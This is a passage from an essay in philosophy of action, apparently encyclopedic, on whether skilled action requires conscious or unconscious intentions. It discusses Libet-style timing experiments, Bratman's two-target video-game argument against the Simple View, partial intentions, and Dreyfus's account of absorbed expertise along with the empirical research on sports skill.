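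Mele also argues from reaction times. In another experiment, people watched the same kind of clock and pressed a button as soon as they detected a signal. Their muscles became active 231 milliseconds after the signal, on average. If detecting the signal gave them an intention to press now, that intention took less than 231 milliseconds to activate their muscles. It would be odd for an intention to flex to take 550 milliseconds, and Mele thinks it much more likely that such intentions arise around the time people report.

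One might object that people in reaction-time experiments form no present-directed intention at all. Perhaps they adopt a conditional intention at the start, to press whenever they detect the signal, and the signal then triggers the press. Mele replies that the same might be true of Libet's participants, who could have intended from the start to flex whenever they felt an urge. The objection also shows how someone could act on an earlier general intention without forming a new one, which (d) allows.

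A conscious intention may still help to cause a movement even if brain activity that predicts the movement comes before the intention. Similarly, someone lights a fuse before it burns, and both the lighting and the burning help to cause the explosion. Some psychologists have gone further than Libet and wrongly inferred from the earlier brain activity that the intention cannot be a cause.

A later model casts doubt on whether the early part of the readiness potential reflects a decision of any kind. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that activity in the brain fluctuates at random and sets off a movement when it happens to cross a threshold. They used an equation of a kind familiar from research on perceptual decisions:

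du = (I − ku)dt + cξ√dt

Here u is the level of activity, I is a weak, constant push towards moving that comes from the instruction to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and c sets the size of the random noise ξ. The push alone brings u up to about I/k, which is below the threshold, so a movement occurs only when a chance run of noise carries u over it. Researchers line up their recordings by the moment of movement and average backwards. Because every recording they keep ends in a crossing, the average slopes upwards, even if the person had decided nothing when the slope began. The model reproduces the shape of the readiness potential until about 150 milliseconds before movement, and the spread of people's waiting times. If it is right, people commit to moving at about the time they report an urge, and most of Libet's gap disappears.

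The reported times are no more reliable than the brain signal. Banks and Isham had people press a button and played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after each press. The later the beep, the later people said they had intended to press. So people seem to work out when they intended to move partly from evidence about when they moved.

Matsuhashi and Hallett sounded tones while people moved whenever they chose, and told them to cancel a movement if they were already thinking about it when a tone sounded. This avoided asking people afterwards when they had first thought of moving. By this measure, people began thinking of moving about 1.4 seconds before they moved, much earlier than clock reports suggest. The experimenters inferred that someone prompted by a tone to check for an intention can find one before she would notice it unprompted. But the tones may have prompted some of the thoughts they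 were meant to detect.

None of this refutes (a), which does not require that the conscious intention start the process. Even on Libet's reading, his participants were conscious of an intention before they moved. *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay Between Conscious and Unconscious Volition* compares their intentions with an intention to order banana ice cream that pops up when someone asks which flavour we prefer. We form such an intention outside consciousness, but we are conscious of it once we have it. Libet's results do not support (a) either, because he told his participants to watch for an urge, and flexing a wrist takes no skill. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* reports the further criticism that such experiments are a poor test of actions people have planned in advance.

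Mele's own example of an unconscious proximal intention is a better test. Experienced drivers flip the indicator before a turn, at the right moment and for a good reason, but may not notice intending to. The psychologist Daniel Wegner would deny that such a driver has an intention, because he takes intentions to be conscious by definition. But even on his view, the driver signals without a conscious intention to, so the example counts against (a) either way.

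### What people notice of their own movements

A typist can be aware of her goal (the word she is trying to produce), her intention to type it now, and her movements (which finger is striking which key). These kinds of awareness usually occur together, but brain stimulation can separate awareness of an intention from awareness of a movement. Triggiani and colleagues describe how Desmurget and colleagues stimulated patients' brains during awake surgery. When they stimulated the right inferior parietal cortex, patients felt a strong intention to move the left hand, arm or foot, and with a stronger current they believed they had moved although no muscle was active. When the researchers stimulated the premotor region, patients' mouths and limbs moved, but the patients denied having moved.

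Logan and Crump tested typists who averaged 68 words a minute. The typists typed whole four-letter words quickly and accurately, but they were significantly slower and less accurate when asked to type only the letters that belong to one hand. Although they had typed for years, they could not readily pick out those letters. Logan and Crump concluded that two control loops develop in skilled typing. Typists consciously control the outer loop, which selects the words, while an inner loop divides the letters between the hands without their awareness.

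Typing speed alone makes it unlikely that typists form a new conscious intention for each keystroke. At 68 words a minute, counting five characters to a word, a typist strikes a key about every 176 milliseconds, which is less time than people took to press a single button after a signal.

In another experiment, reported in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship* (2010), Logan and Crump secretly corrected some of typists' errors on the screen and inserted errors into words they had typed correctly. The typists tended to take credit for the corrections and to blame themselves for the inserted errors. But they slowed down after keystrokes that really were wrong, even when the screen showed the right letter, and did not slow down after the inserted errors. So they judged their typing largely by whether the intended word appeared, while the control of their fingers responded to what the fingers had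 actually done.

Fourneret and Jeannerod found something similar in people who were not using any special skill. In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor Performance in Normal Subjects* (1998), they asked people to draw a line straight ahead of them. The participants could see the line but not their own hand, and a computer sometimes tilted the visible line by up to ten degrees to one side. They successfully kept the line straight by steering their hand the other way. When asked which way their hand had gone, participants greatly underestimated how far it had veered and tended to describe a movement close to the straight line they had seen.

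There is no reason to doubt that these people consciously intended to draw a straight line, but they were unaware of the movement they made to do it. They almost certainly had no conscious intention to veer, since someone who means to steer left does not usually believe afterwards that she went straight. A typist might consciously intend to type a "t" without knowing which hand she will use, so the experiment with one-handed letters tests her awareness of the movement more directly than her awareness of intending each letter.

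### Whether claim (a) is true

The typing results are enough to reject (a) for the parts of a skilled performance. A typist skilfully strikes the correct key with the correct hand, but she has no conscious intention to use that hand. A defender of (a) could deny that using that hand for that letter is something she does, rather than something that happens in her as she types a word. This would restrict (a) to whole acts, and it would then leave out much of what practice improves. The driver's signal is evidence against even the restricted claim, though weaker evidence than the typing experiments, because a driver might be conscious of intending to signal and immediately forget it.

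A more plausible requirement is that a person be able to become conscious of her intention, even if she isn't conscious of it at the time. Some philosophers defend this by arguing that we can criticise people for having inconsistent intentions only if they could have noticed the conflict. Roger Chaffin and Topher Logan's study of a pianist preparing a piece suggests how skilled action could meet this requirement. She attended first to basic matters, such as how to strike successive keys, and later to phrasing and the feelings she wanted to convey. Eventually she could shift her attention back and forth between them. So while she was thinking about building tension, she could have had an intention about her fingers that she was able to notice but didn't.

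The typists might also have an intention of this kind if they can, with effort, go back to choosing which hand types a letter. If they have lost that ability for good, then on the weaker requirement they do not intend to use one hand or the other.

The player can attend to her left foot in practice, when her coach slows the shot down, but a shot in a game may be too quick for that. So she can plant her foot skilfully without consciously intending to, and (a) is false. But (b) may still be true, because she could be acting on an intention that she doesn't notice.

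## Whether doing something intentionally requires intending to do it

An unnoticed intention to plant her foot would be enough to make claim (b) true of the player. Such an intention would be hard to detect, but nobody needs to detect it if the Simple View is true. The Simple View holds that anyone who does A intentionally intends to do A. It implies that if the player plants her foot intentionally, she intends to plant it, even if she doesn't notice the intention.

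### The appeal of the Simple View

Bratman, who rejects the Simple View, explains its appeal with the example of starting a car. Someone who starts her car intentionally surely intends to do something, and since starting the car is what she does intentionally, it is natural to think that she intends to start it. The Simple View requires only that she intend this while she acts, not that she form the intention in a separate mental event each time. It also suggests an answer to Anscombe's question about how the uses of "intention" are connected. A driver who planned this morning to start her car at noon, and now starts it, has carried out her intention.

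One argument against the Simple View begins with the claim, which Grice and Gilbert Harman defended, that people intend only what they believe they will do. Davidson's copier doubts that he is making ten copies, so if he makes them intentionally, he does so without intending to. Bratman points out that a defender of the Simple View can reverse the argument and say that because the copier makes ten copies intentionally, he intends to make them, and so people can intend what they doubt they will do. The reversed argument is at least as plausible, since people who know they are forgetful still seem to intend to run errands. Bratman wanted an argument that would be harder to reverse.

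### Two games at once

Bratman's counterexample to the Simple View is a video game, which he describes in three stages. In the first, a player guides a missile towards a single target. The player is skilled, but the game is difficult and he doubts that he will succeed. He hits the target in just the way he was trying to, and it seems that he hits it intentionally. The Simple View implies that he intended to hit it. Bratman doesn't object at this stage, because he thinks people can intend to do things they doubt they will succeed in doing.

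In a second version of the case, the gamer is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 but misses target 2. Missing target 2 doesn't make his hitting target 1 any less intentional, so the Simple View implies that he intended to hit target 1. But he tried just as hard to hit target 2, with as much skill and as little confidence, so if he intended to hit target 1, he must have intended to hit target 2 as well. This is still acceptable, since he could in principle have hit both.

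Finally, suppose that the games are linked and the gamer knows it. He gets a reward for hitting either target, but if he is about to hit both at once, the machines shut down. He decides to play both games anyway, which is sensible if the games are hard enough. Suppose he has a one-in-five chance with each hand, the chances are independent, and the missiles always arrive together. He would win 20 per cent of the time if he played one game, but 32 per cent if he played both, with the machines shutting down 4 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, playing both is better whenever his chance with each hand is below one half.

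He hits target 1, again by skill. Bratman's argument can then be set out as follows:

1. The gamer hits target 1 intentionally.
2. His attitudes to the two targets are alike, so he intends to hit target 1 only if he also intends to hit target 2.
3. It is irrational to intend each of two things while knowing that one cannot do both.
4. The gamer is not irrational.
5. So he does not intend to hit both targets (from 3 and 4), and therefore does not intend to hit target 1 (from 2).
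6. So he does something intentionally without intending to do it, and the Simple View is false (from 1 and 5).

Premise 3 follows from what Bratman calls strong consistency, the requirement that a rational person's intentions be jointly achievable given her beliefs. Desires don't have to meet this requirement. Someone who knows she has time for only one can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but it would be irrational to intend both. Since the Simple View is meant to hold for every intentional action, one rational gamer is enough for the argument.

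### What makes the hit intentional

If the gamer does not intend to hit target 1, something else must distinguish his hit from Archie's lucky bullseye. Much of the difference is skill. Bratman proposes, as a rough sufficient condition, that a person does A intentionally if:

1. she wants to do A, and for that reason intends to try to do A;
2. she does A in the course of carrying out that intention;
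3. she does A in the way she was trying to; and
4. (2) and (3) depend, in an appropriate way, on her relevant skills.

A novice might badly want to hit the target, jerk the controls at random and hit it. He meets the first two parts, and also the third if jerking the controls was his way of trying. But he fails the fourth, because he didn't use skill to guide the missile there. The gamer meets all four without intending to hit target 1. He intends to try to hit it, and his skill in steering the missile connects that more modest intention with the hit.

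Bratman doesn't explain when success depends on skill "in an appropriate way", so the condition doesn't solve the problem of deviant causation. The condition also doesn't settle whether people can act intentionally without meeting it. They presumably do when they raise an arm, which takes no skill.

### Whether he intentionally hits target 1 or only one of the two

A defender of the Simple View could reject premise 1 and say that the gamer intentionally hits one of the two targets, but does not intentionally hit target 1. The gamer would then only have to intend to hit one of the two, which is a consistent intention.

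This would be the right description of some similar cases. Suppose you face a single target whose label is on the back, so you know that it must be one of the two but can't tell which. You shoot, and it turns out to be target 1. You have intentionally hit one of the two targets, but you have not intentionally hit target 1. The same seems true if you have one gun, can only aim it roughly at two targets standing close together, and happen to hit target 1.

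The gamer, however, aims at each target separately. He corrects one hand by watching target 1 and the other by watching target 2, and he stops because he sees that he has hit target 1, not because a machine tells him that he has hit one or the other. Bratman thinks it is then too weak to say only that he intentionally hit one of them, and this seems right. If a friend asked why he nudged the first missile upwards, he would say he was trying to hit target 1, without needing to mention the other target. But "in order to hit target 1" also sounds like it states his intention, so the reply that defends premise 1 makes the conclusion harder to believe.

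Premise 2 is hard to deny. The only obvious difference between the targets is that the gamer hit one and missed the other, and people can intend to do something whether or not they succeed. If that difference affected what he intended, his intention would depend on where the missiles landed.

### Whether a rational person can intend both

Critics have had more to say about premise 3. They object that only future-directed intentions may have to be consistent, because people use those to plan. Bratman replies that the gamer may have planned his day around the games. When the time comes, his intentions about them become intentions to act now, but he still relies on them in planning the rest of the day. Bratman adds that nobody thinks beliefs about the present are freer to conflict than beliefs about the future. This comparison is less convincing, because beliefs have to be consistent for a different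 reason, which is that conflicting beliefs cannot all be true. Intentions have to be consistent for the sake of coordination, and an intention that lasts half a second may coordinate nothing. But Bratman's first reply is enough for the argument, since we can suppose that the gamer planned to play.

A harder objection to answer is that inconsistent intentions, though usually irrational, can be rational when someone has a good reason for them. The gamer has a good reason, because pursuing both targets is his best way to win. Speaks (2004), in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, compares him to the author in the paradox of the preface. She believes every statement in her book, but she also believes that a book of that length must contain a mistake. She knows that her beliefs cannot all be true, but she may still be rational.

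Bratman replies that the gamer does not need to break the rule. To give himself the best chance of winning, he only has to try to hit each target, and he can make both attempts. He may intend to try to hit each without intending to hit either.

This reply works only if people can try to do something without intending to do it. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, reports that some critics deny this, arguing that trying to do something implies intending to do it, or that having a goal just is intending to achieve it. Speaks notes that anyone attracted to the Simple View is likely to agree that trying implies intending.

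Hugh McCann, the best-known defender of the Simple View, objects that Bratman ends up with too many states that resemble intentions. In his 1987 book, Bratman accepted that the gamer steers each missile "with the intention" of hitting its target, but he called the phrase ambiguous. On his account, the gamer only "endeavours" to hit each target, meaning that a desire to hit it guides his actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this threatens the connection between the uses of "intention" that a theory was supposed to explain. Calling the guiding desire an intention is simpler and lets one keep the Simple View, say that the gamer intends to hit both targets, and treat consistency as a demand that good reasons can outweigh.

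Núñez shows that someone who takes this course can still hold that rationality strictly requires some kind of consistency. He starts from a similar problem about means and ends. Suppose you intend to fly to Venice tomorrow and have to wake at six to catch the plane, but your neighbour's donkey wakes you at six every morning. You need not intend to wake at six, because you will wake then whether or not you intend to. Philosophers therefore tend to say that rational people intend the means they believe they must intend to achieve their ends, but need not intend every means they believe is necessary.

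Núñez makes the same change to the rule about consistency. On his version, it is irrational to intend two things if you believe that intending one would itself prevent the other. The gamer does not break this rule, because he is not confident enough to believe that intending to hit target 1 would lead him to hit it and so keep him from hitting target 2. If target 1 were easy, he would believe this, and intending to hit both would be irrational. Núñez does not argue that his rule should replace the stricter one, but anyone who thinks the gamer rationally intends both could accept his.

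The weaker rule fits the gamer well, but it also allows intentions that would be useless for planning. A traveller might be on standby for two evening flights, one to Rome and one to Paris, and doubt that she will get a seat on either. Under Núñez's rule, she may intend to fly to Rome tonight and also intend to fly to Paris tonight. But she could not sensibly book a hotel in either city based on those intentions, and if a friend asked about her plans, she would probably say that she was trying to get on one of the flights. This favours Bratman's description of such cases, at least for those who think that an intention settles what a person will do.

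Sverdlik (1996), in *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'*, agrees with Bratman that the Simple View is probably false but argues that Bratman's video game example does not refute it. He also doubts the principle of consistency. Di Nucci (2009), in *Simply, false*, defends Bratman's argument against Sverdlik, McCann and three other critics.

### Partial intentions

Richard Holton (2008) looks for a middle position in *Partial Belief, Partial Intention*, proposing that people can partly intend things, just as they can be partly confident of them. In his main example, your library books are so overdue that you will lose your borrowing rights unless you return or renew them today. You could drop them off on your way home from a seminar, but you know that you may be thinking about the discussion and cycle straight past the library. You could also renew them online from home, where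 you keep your password, but you would need your laptop. So you take both the books and the laptop to the seminar.

Holton defines an intention as partial if it aims at some end and the person has at least one alternative intention for achieving the same end. For example, you might partially intend to return the books and partially intend to renew them. Holton holds partial intentions to a weaker standard of consistency, like the one for partial beliefs. Someone can reasonably be 45 per cent confident that it will rain and 55 per cent confident that it won't, although both can't be true.

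If the gamer partially intends to hit each target, he can be rational and still have an intention to hit target 1. The Simple View would then survive in a weaker form, in which anyone who does A intentionally at least partially intends to do it.

Some philosophers doubt that we need partial intentions. Ginet, reviewing Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, thinks that ordinary intentions are enough if we describe their contents correctly. For example, you intend to return the books if you remember, and to renew them if you don't. Someone who knows that a set of double doors opens only one way, but not which, may push one side and pull the other. Ginet would say that she intends to push and pull, and to open the doors by one of these actions. On this approach, the gamer intends to shoot at both targets, and to win by one of these actions.

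In *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, Archer agrees with Holton that the account must explain why it is not irrational to have both a plan to return your library books and a plan to renew them, and why it would be irrational to leave the books or the laptop behind while you still had both plans. A single intention to return or renew the books explains only the first, because you could carry it out by renewing the books, without packing them. Archer's solution, which is close to Bratman's, is that you intend to try to return the books and also intend to try to renew them. You can make both attempts, and you have to pack the books for one and the laptop for the other.

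Holton objected that if you cycle home and find the books still in your bag, you never tried to return them. Archer replies that people can intend to try something without ever trying it, just as someone can intend to kick a ball but have a stroke before she moves.

Archer also argues that Holton's definition only describes the cases that a theory of partial intention should explain. This seems especially damaging if we want to use partial intentions to rescue the Simple View. Everyone already accepts that the gamer's attitude to target 1 comes with a similar attitude to target 2, as the definition requires. But the definition gives no reason to call that attitude an intention, when Bratman would call it endeavouring.

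### Intending something else

In Bratman's view, someone who does A intentionally must generally intend something, but it need not be A. The gamer may intend to try to hit each target, to hit each one if he can, or just to hit one of the two. Bratman presents this as a version of what he calls the Single Phenomenon View.

Bratman says that doing A is in the "motivational potential" of a person's intention to do B if, given her desires and beliefs, she could do A intentionally while carrying out that intention. For example, hitting target 1 is in the motivational potential of the gamer's intention to try to hit it. The notion doesn't explain why the hit is intentional, because its definition already mentions doing things intentionally. Bratman describes it as a placeholder for a fuller theory, which would replace it with specific conditions like the four-part one.

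The notion is also useful outside video games. Suppose a man intends to run a marathon and believes that he will wear down his sneakers. The sneakers are a family heirloom, and he is aware as he runs that he is ruining them. Bratman thinks that he wears them down intentionally but does not intend to wear them down. If he also intends to reach the track by nine, he will think about how to get there and change his route if a road is closed. He has no similar attitude toward wearing down his sneakers, and he would not look for a rougher road if they were tougher than he expected.

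Speaks finds this case more convincing than the video game. Unlike the video game, it does not depend on any rule about consistent intentions, since the runner can both finish the race and ruin his shoes. Partial intentions do not explain the case either, because he does not wear down his sneakers as a means to anything.

The case depends on the claim that he wears them down intentionally, and a defender of the Simple View can say that he only does it knowingly. Many people would hesitate to call it intentional if the sneakers were an ordinary pair, which is why Bratman makes them an heirloom. Bratman thinks we classify actions as intentional partly in order to hold people responsible, and people are responsible for bad effects they foresee. In *Norms and the Knobe Effect* (2010), Holton suggests more specifically that a person violates a norm intentionally if she knows she is violating it,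 but conforms to one intentionally only if she lets it guide her. This would explain why it matters that the sneakers are an heirloom, assuming the runner's family expects him to look after them.

Anscombe's man at the pump provides a more serious version of the case. Suppose he is paid to fill the tank and keeps pumping after he learns the water is poisoned. He does not want to harm the people in the house, and poisoning them does not help him earn his wages. It would be odd to deny that he poisons them intentionally, but if he does so without intending to, the Simple View is false.

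One could accept all of this and change the Simple View only slightly, by saying that people do something intentionally only if they intend it or expect it to result from what they intend. Bratman traces this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who called foreseen consequences "obliquely" intentional. It covers the runner and the man at the pump, but not the gamer, who neither intends nor expects to hit target 1.

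Bratman also has to explain how intending to try to hit a target differs from intending to hit it, since both lead the gamer to move his hands in the same way. He answers that intentions guide planning as well as action. Someone who intends to hit target 1 must give up any intention that she knows conflicts with hitting it, while someone who only intends to try need not. This difference would show in what else the gamer was prepared to plan, but not in how he played.

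### Changing gear

The gamer and the runner are not acting automatically, but Di Nucci thinks that more routine behaviour also provides counterexamples to the Simple View. In *Mindlessness* (2013), he argues that what people do from habit or skill, without thinking about it, is mostly as intentional and rational as what they do with thought. Someone who turns off the alarm, brushes her teeth and puts the kettle on is acting in the same sense as she does during the rest of the day. On the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2014), he says that such behaviour is another reason, besides Bratman's, to distinguish what people intend from what they do intentionally.

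Di Nucci's examples included waking a flatmate and changing gear while driving. In *The Simple View again*, McCann (2011) objects that it is far from obvious that the people in these examples lack the relevant intentions. He also points out that they are not doing anything they believed they could not do, so the examples do not bear directly on the questions about rationality that led Bratman to reject the Simple View. Di Nucci accepts the second point but replies that McCann has misunderstood how the argument was supposed to work.

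The first objection is the important one. An experienced driver can change gear without noticing any intention to, but people can have intentions they don't notice, so Di Nucci needs some other reason to say that the driver has none. Bratman's contrast between getting to the track and wearing down the sneakers suggests a test. If the gear lever sticks, the driver will press the clutch again and look for another way into third gear. In this respect, her attitude to changing gear is like the runner's to getting to the track by nine. Di Nucci could answer that she forms an intention only when the lever sticks, and relied on habit alone until then. The test cannot rule this out, but it makes the gear change a much weaker counterexample than the sneakers.

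Routine acts that go wrong don't clearly show that someone can do something intentionally without intending to do it. Di Nucci describes someone who is driving his partner to the airport along a road he normally takes to work. At the usual junction, he turns off towards work. He clearly didn't intend to go that way, since he still intended to go to the airport. But it is doubtful that he took the turn intentionally, because most people would call it a slip. Routine acts that go well don't settle the question either, because it is hard to show that the intention is missing.

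### Whether claim (b) is true

The sneakers count against the Simple View but not against (b), because (b) is about skilled acts and wearing down a pair of shoes takes no skill. The gamer is a counterexample to both. He hits target 1 skilfully, and if Bratman is right, he has no intention to hit it, conscious or not. This makes (b) false if intentions are the states that people use to settle what they will do and plan around it.

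Someone who calls any desire that guides behaviour an intention can still say that the gamer intends to hit both targets, and so can keep (b). But (b) then requires only that skilled people be guided by a desire to do the particular thing they do. The player is certainly guided by a desire to make her shot, but it is much less clear that she has any desire about her left foot, and we cannot infer one just because she plants it well. Bratman himself thinks that a skilled shooter can plant her foot intentionally while intending only to shoot. The gamer's case does not count against (c), since he does at least intend to try.

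## The case that expert performance needs no intention

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts at their best do not need even an intention to try. If he was right, claim (c) is false for the most skilled performances.

### From following rules to responding

*Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes five stages that adults go through when they learn a skill from an instructor. A novice driver follows rules about things anyone can recognise, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine. A competent driver has learned to notice more than she can deal with, so she adopts a plan that lets her ignore most of it. If she leaves a motorway too fast, she works out from her speed and the road surface that she has to slow down, and then chooses how. A proficient driver sees immediately that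 she is going too fast and only has to choose how hard to brake. An expert feels that she has to slow down, and her foot does the right thing without her making a choice.

Chess players go through the same stages. Grandmasters can play at five to ten seconds a move, or even faster, without playing much worse. At that speed they have little time to compare alternatives. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a master can tell apart roughly 50,000 types of position. He thinks practice gradually sorts positions into groups that call for the same move, so a grandmaster sees what to play as soon as she sees the board.

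Dreyfus takes his explanation of the expert stage from the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people and higher animals always tend towards a "maximal grip" on their situation. When we look at a large painting, for example, we sense that we are too close and step back until we can take in both the whole and the details, without first calculating the distance. Dreyfus thinks that an expert tennis player swings in the same way. When she is absorbed in the game, she feels her arm going up and the racket moving into position to complete a pattern that includes the court, the ball and her running opponent. She can sense whether she is getting closer to completing it, but she could not describe the racket's angle beforehand and may never be aware of it.

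It is puzzling how a player could sense that she is getting closer to a goal without representing the goal. Merleau-Ponty answered by comparing her to a soap bubble. The film becomes a sphere because each bit of soap responds to the forces next to it, and nothing in the film has to represent a sphere. Dreyfus adds a theory from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, according to which learning shapes the brain's possible states of activity into something like a landscape of hills and valleys. What the player sees puts her brain on a particular slope, and she makes the movements that take it downhill, without needing to represent the lowest point.

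### The argument against intentions

Stated as an argument, the position is:

1. To act on an intention, a person must be in a mental state that represents her goal and causes the movements that achieve it.
2. An absorbed expert experiences no such state. She experiences the situation as drawing her movements out of her.
3. A sense of getting closer to a good fit with the situation, or further from it, is enough to guide her, and neither her mind nor her brain has to represent that fit in advance.
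4. So an absorbed expert acts skilfully without acting on an intention.

Dreyfus was arguing against Searle, his colleague at Berkeley, whose "intention in action" is a state of the kind the first premise describes. Searle thought that a person could know that she, and not an electrode in her brain, was moving her arm only by experiencing such an intention. Dreyfus replied that an electrode compels the patient to move, whereas the tennis player lets the game move her and could stop if she wanted to. He accepted that people experience such intentions when they are learning or when something interrupts them, but he objected that Searle treated these special cases as the normal ones.

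The second premise is plausible as a description of experience. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, list some of Dreyfus's everyday examples, such as rolling over in bed or gesturing while talking, and few people would say that they feel themselves causing these movements. But Searle allows that an intention in action can be unconscious, so the lack of this experience does not show that there is no intention. Sean Kelly, who has written with Dreyfus, replies that a child who finds the refrigerator light on whenever she opens the door may conclude that it is always on. Someone who notices an intention to type an "f" whenever he attends to his typing may be making the same mistake if he concludes that he has one even when he isn't attending. The comparison is fair, but it only removes one reason for believing in unnoticed intentions. It does not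 show that there are none, just as the child cannot tell by looking that the light goes off when the door is closed.

Dreyfus sometimes compared absorbed experts to a pilot following a radio beacon, who hears a signal only when he strays off course, and he likened Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers. Zahavi (2012), in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, asks how there can be a phenomenology of such states if the swimmers experience nothing. If they experience nothing, their experience cannot be evidence that they have no intention.

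The third premise is probably true of the angle of the racket, but the angle is only a detail of how the player returns the ball. If asked what she was trying to do, she could say that she was trying to keep the ball away from her opponent, and she can intend that without representing any angle. Dreyfus's own account of the fifth stage suggests as much, since he writes that the expert "sees how to achieve his goal". The expert no longer chooses the goal, but Al doesn't choose to unlock his office door every morning either, and Mele had good reason to say that Al still intends to unlock it.

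Webber (2002), in *Doing without representation*, argues that Dreyfus shows only that *conceptual* representations need not govern an action, and that other kinds of representation still might. A motor representation could be one of these. Thompson would reject the first premise, since on his view a player who is intentionally returning the ball intends to return it, whatever her brain represents.

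### Explaining goals by what the surroundings offer

Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld have developed Dreyfus's position into a more general theory centred on affordances, the possibilities for action that the surroundings offer to someone with the right abilities. *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality* (Kiverstein and Rietveld 2015) describes a girl learning to ride a bicycle. She has always known that people ride bicycles, but once she can ride, the pedals and handlebars offer her things she can do herself. If she thought about every small bodily adjustment, she would soon fall off. They conclude that someone acting skilfully and without reflection has "no intention or goal in mind" that she acts to bring about.

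Any room offers far more possibilities for action, or affordances, than a person acts on. An apple next to the computer is tempting before lunch and easy to ignore afterwards. *Skilled we-intentionality* (Kiverstein, Rietveld and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain people's goals instead of starting from them, because saying that people respond to whatever suits their goals only raises the question of why they have those goals. On this account, a person's needs, skills and past practice make certain affordances stand out, and each affordance that stands out makes her ready to act in a certain way. These states of readiness settle into a pattern without any central control, and she acts to improve her grip on the situation as a whole.

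Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which people lifted planks off a moving conveyor belt and could hold them only by the ends. When two people worked side by side, each lifted short planks alone, but they spontaneously began to lift together as the planks approached the limit of their arm span. Their behaviour depended on the ratio of arm span to plank length. Kiverstein and colleagues take this to show that people can coordinate without first representing who will do what and when. They criticise Bratman for explaining how people make plans together but not how they carry them out.

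The length of the planks explains when people began to cooperate, but not why they were lifting planks at all. They were doing that because the experimenters had asked them to. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that the instructions produced a slower state of readiness, which lasted for the whole experiment and controlled the faster states concerned with each plank. But most philosophers would say that someone has an intention if she gets into a state by agreeing to do a task, stays in it until the task is over and organises her smaller acts around it. The theory may explain what such an intention consists of, but it would then be wrong to say that skilled people act without one.

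### McDowell's reply

In a 2005 address to the American Philosophical Association, Dreyfus turned his argument against McDowell, who holds that adults draw on their conceptual capacities in everything they perceive and do on purpose. McDowell replied that Dreyfus had misunderstood him. As Zahavi explains, Dreyfus assumed that people use reason only when they stand back from what they are doing, an assumption McDowell considered part of the "Myth of the Disembodied Intellect". McDowell held that unreflective action already involves rationality. Ward, in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, argues similarly against theories that treat reasoning as a separate layer on top of bodily skill. Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, admitted misreading McDowell but still held that a person totally absorbed in what she is doing ceases to be a subject.

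They also disagreed about Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees who became unable to throw to first base. Dreyfus thought that Knoblauch failed because he had started thinking about his throwing. McDowell thought that even if Knoblauch paid no attention to his throwing when he was playing well, he knew that he was throwing to first base to get a runner out. McDowell also thought that a chess master playing at high speed could explain why he made a move.

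*Mind, Reason and Being-in-the-World*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book about the debate, objects that such explanations are banal. "I was trying to get him out" does not explain why Knoblauch released the ball at one moment and not another, and if Dreyfus is right, any more detailed explanation is a reconstruction made afterwards. This is a good objection to the claim that concepts are involved in every detail of skilled experience. It does not show that Knoblauch had no intention, because getting the runner out is the kind of thing people intend, and "I was trying to get him out" would be a good answer to Anscombe's question "Why?"

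### Golfers and batsmen

Dreyfus relied mostly on descriptions of experience and made little use of research on expertise. Philosophers sympathetic to his position have since looked to that research for support. In *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, Bermúdez examines three findings they cite.

Skilled people can perform worse when they attend to how they do something. Flegal and Anderson asked some expert golfers to describe their putting technique and gave others an unrelated task. Those who had described their technique then needed twice as many attempts to sink a putt. Beilock and colleagues found that expert golfers putted more accurately when distracted from their own performance than when they had to focus on it, while novices did better when they focused. These results fit Dreyfus's claim in *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007) that monitoring what we do while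 we do it reduces our performance "to at best competence".

Experts also seem to remember little of what they did. In another study by Beilock and colleagues, expert golfers and novices who had never played golf listed the steps in a typical putt and later the steps they had taken in their own last putt. The experts were students who had played for a school team for at least two years or had a handicap below 8. They gave longer descriptions of a typical putt than the novices, but shorter descriptions of the putt they had just made. The basketball player Larry Bird said that he had often passed the ball and "not realized I've passed it until a moment or so later".

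Finally, experts can be wrong about their own technique. Cricket coaches tell batsmen to keep their eyes on the ball, and many batsmen believe that they do. Land and McLeod recorded the eye movements of a professional, a successful amateur and a weak club player. The batsmen watched the ball for about the first fifth of a second and then looked ahead to where they expected it to bounce. Better players looked ahead faster. The batsmen then followed the ball again, but lost sight of it before it reached the bat.

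### An intention that steers attention

Bermúdez thinks these findings count against conscious control of each step but not against an intention. Following the philosopher David Papineau, he distinguishes a basic action, which someone can simply decide to do, from the components of that action, which practice has made automatic. For an experienced cyclist, riding to work is a basic action, and keeping her balance is a component of it. Attending to the components causes what he calls the yips, which probably happened to the golfers who described their technique. He uses the word "choking" only for a different failure, in which a player's mind wanders from the action itself, perhaps to what will happen if she loses.

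An experiment by DeCaro and colleagues suggests that pressure can harm performance in two ways. When other people were watching, participants did worse on tasks that make little use of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and work on it, but no worse on tasks that depend on it. When the stakes were high, they did worse on the tasks that depend on working memory but not on the others. Being watched may lead people to monitor what they normally do automatically, while high stakes may distract them with worries unrelated to the task.

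The golf experiments varied what people attended to, not what they intended. The golfers who had just described their technique presumably intended to sink the putt as much as the others did, so the experiments cannot show that experts putt better without an intention. The memory study has the same limitation, since a golfer who forgets the steps in her putt may still remember that she was trying to sink it.

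Later evidence also suggests that the batsmen were less mistaken than they seemed. Mann and colleagues compared some of the world's best batsmen with good club players. The best kept turning their heads with the ball and looked ahead twice, first to where it would bounce and then to where it would meet the bat. This let them see the ball at the moment they hit it much more reliably than the club players did. Bermúdez concludes that the coaches' advice describes the best players fairly well, which is a little generous, because even they look away from the ball. But a batsman can know that he is trying to hit the ball even if he is mistaken about where he looks.

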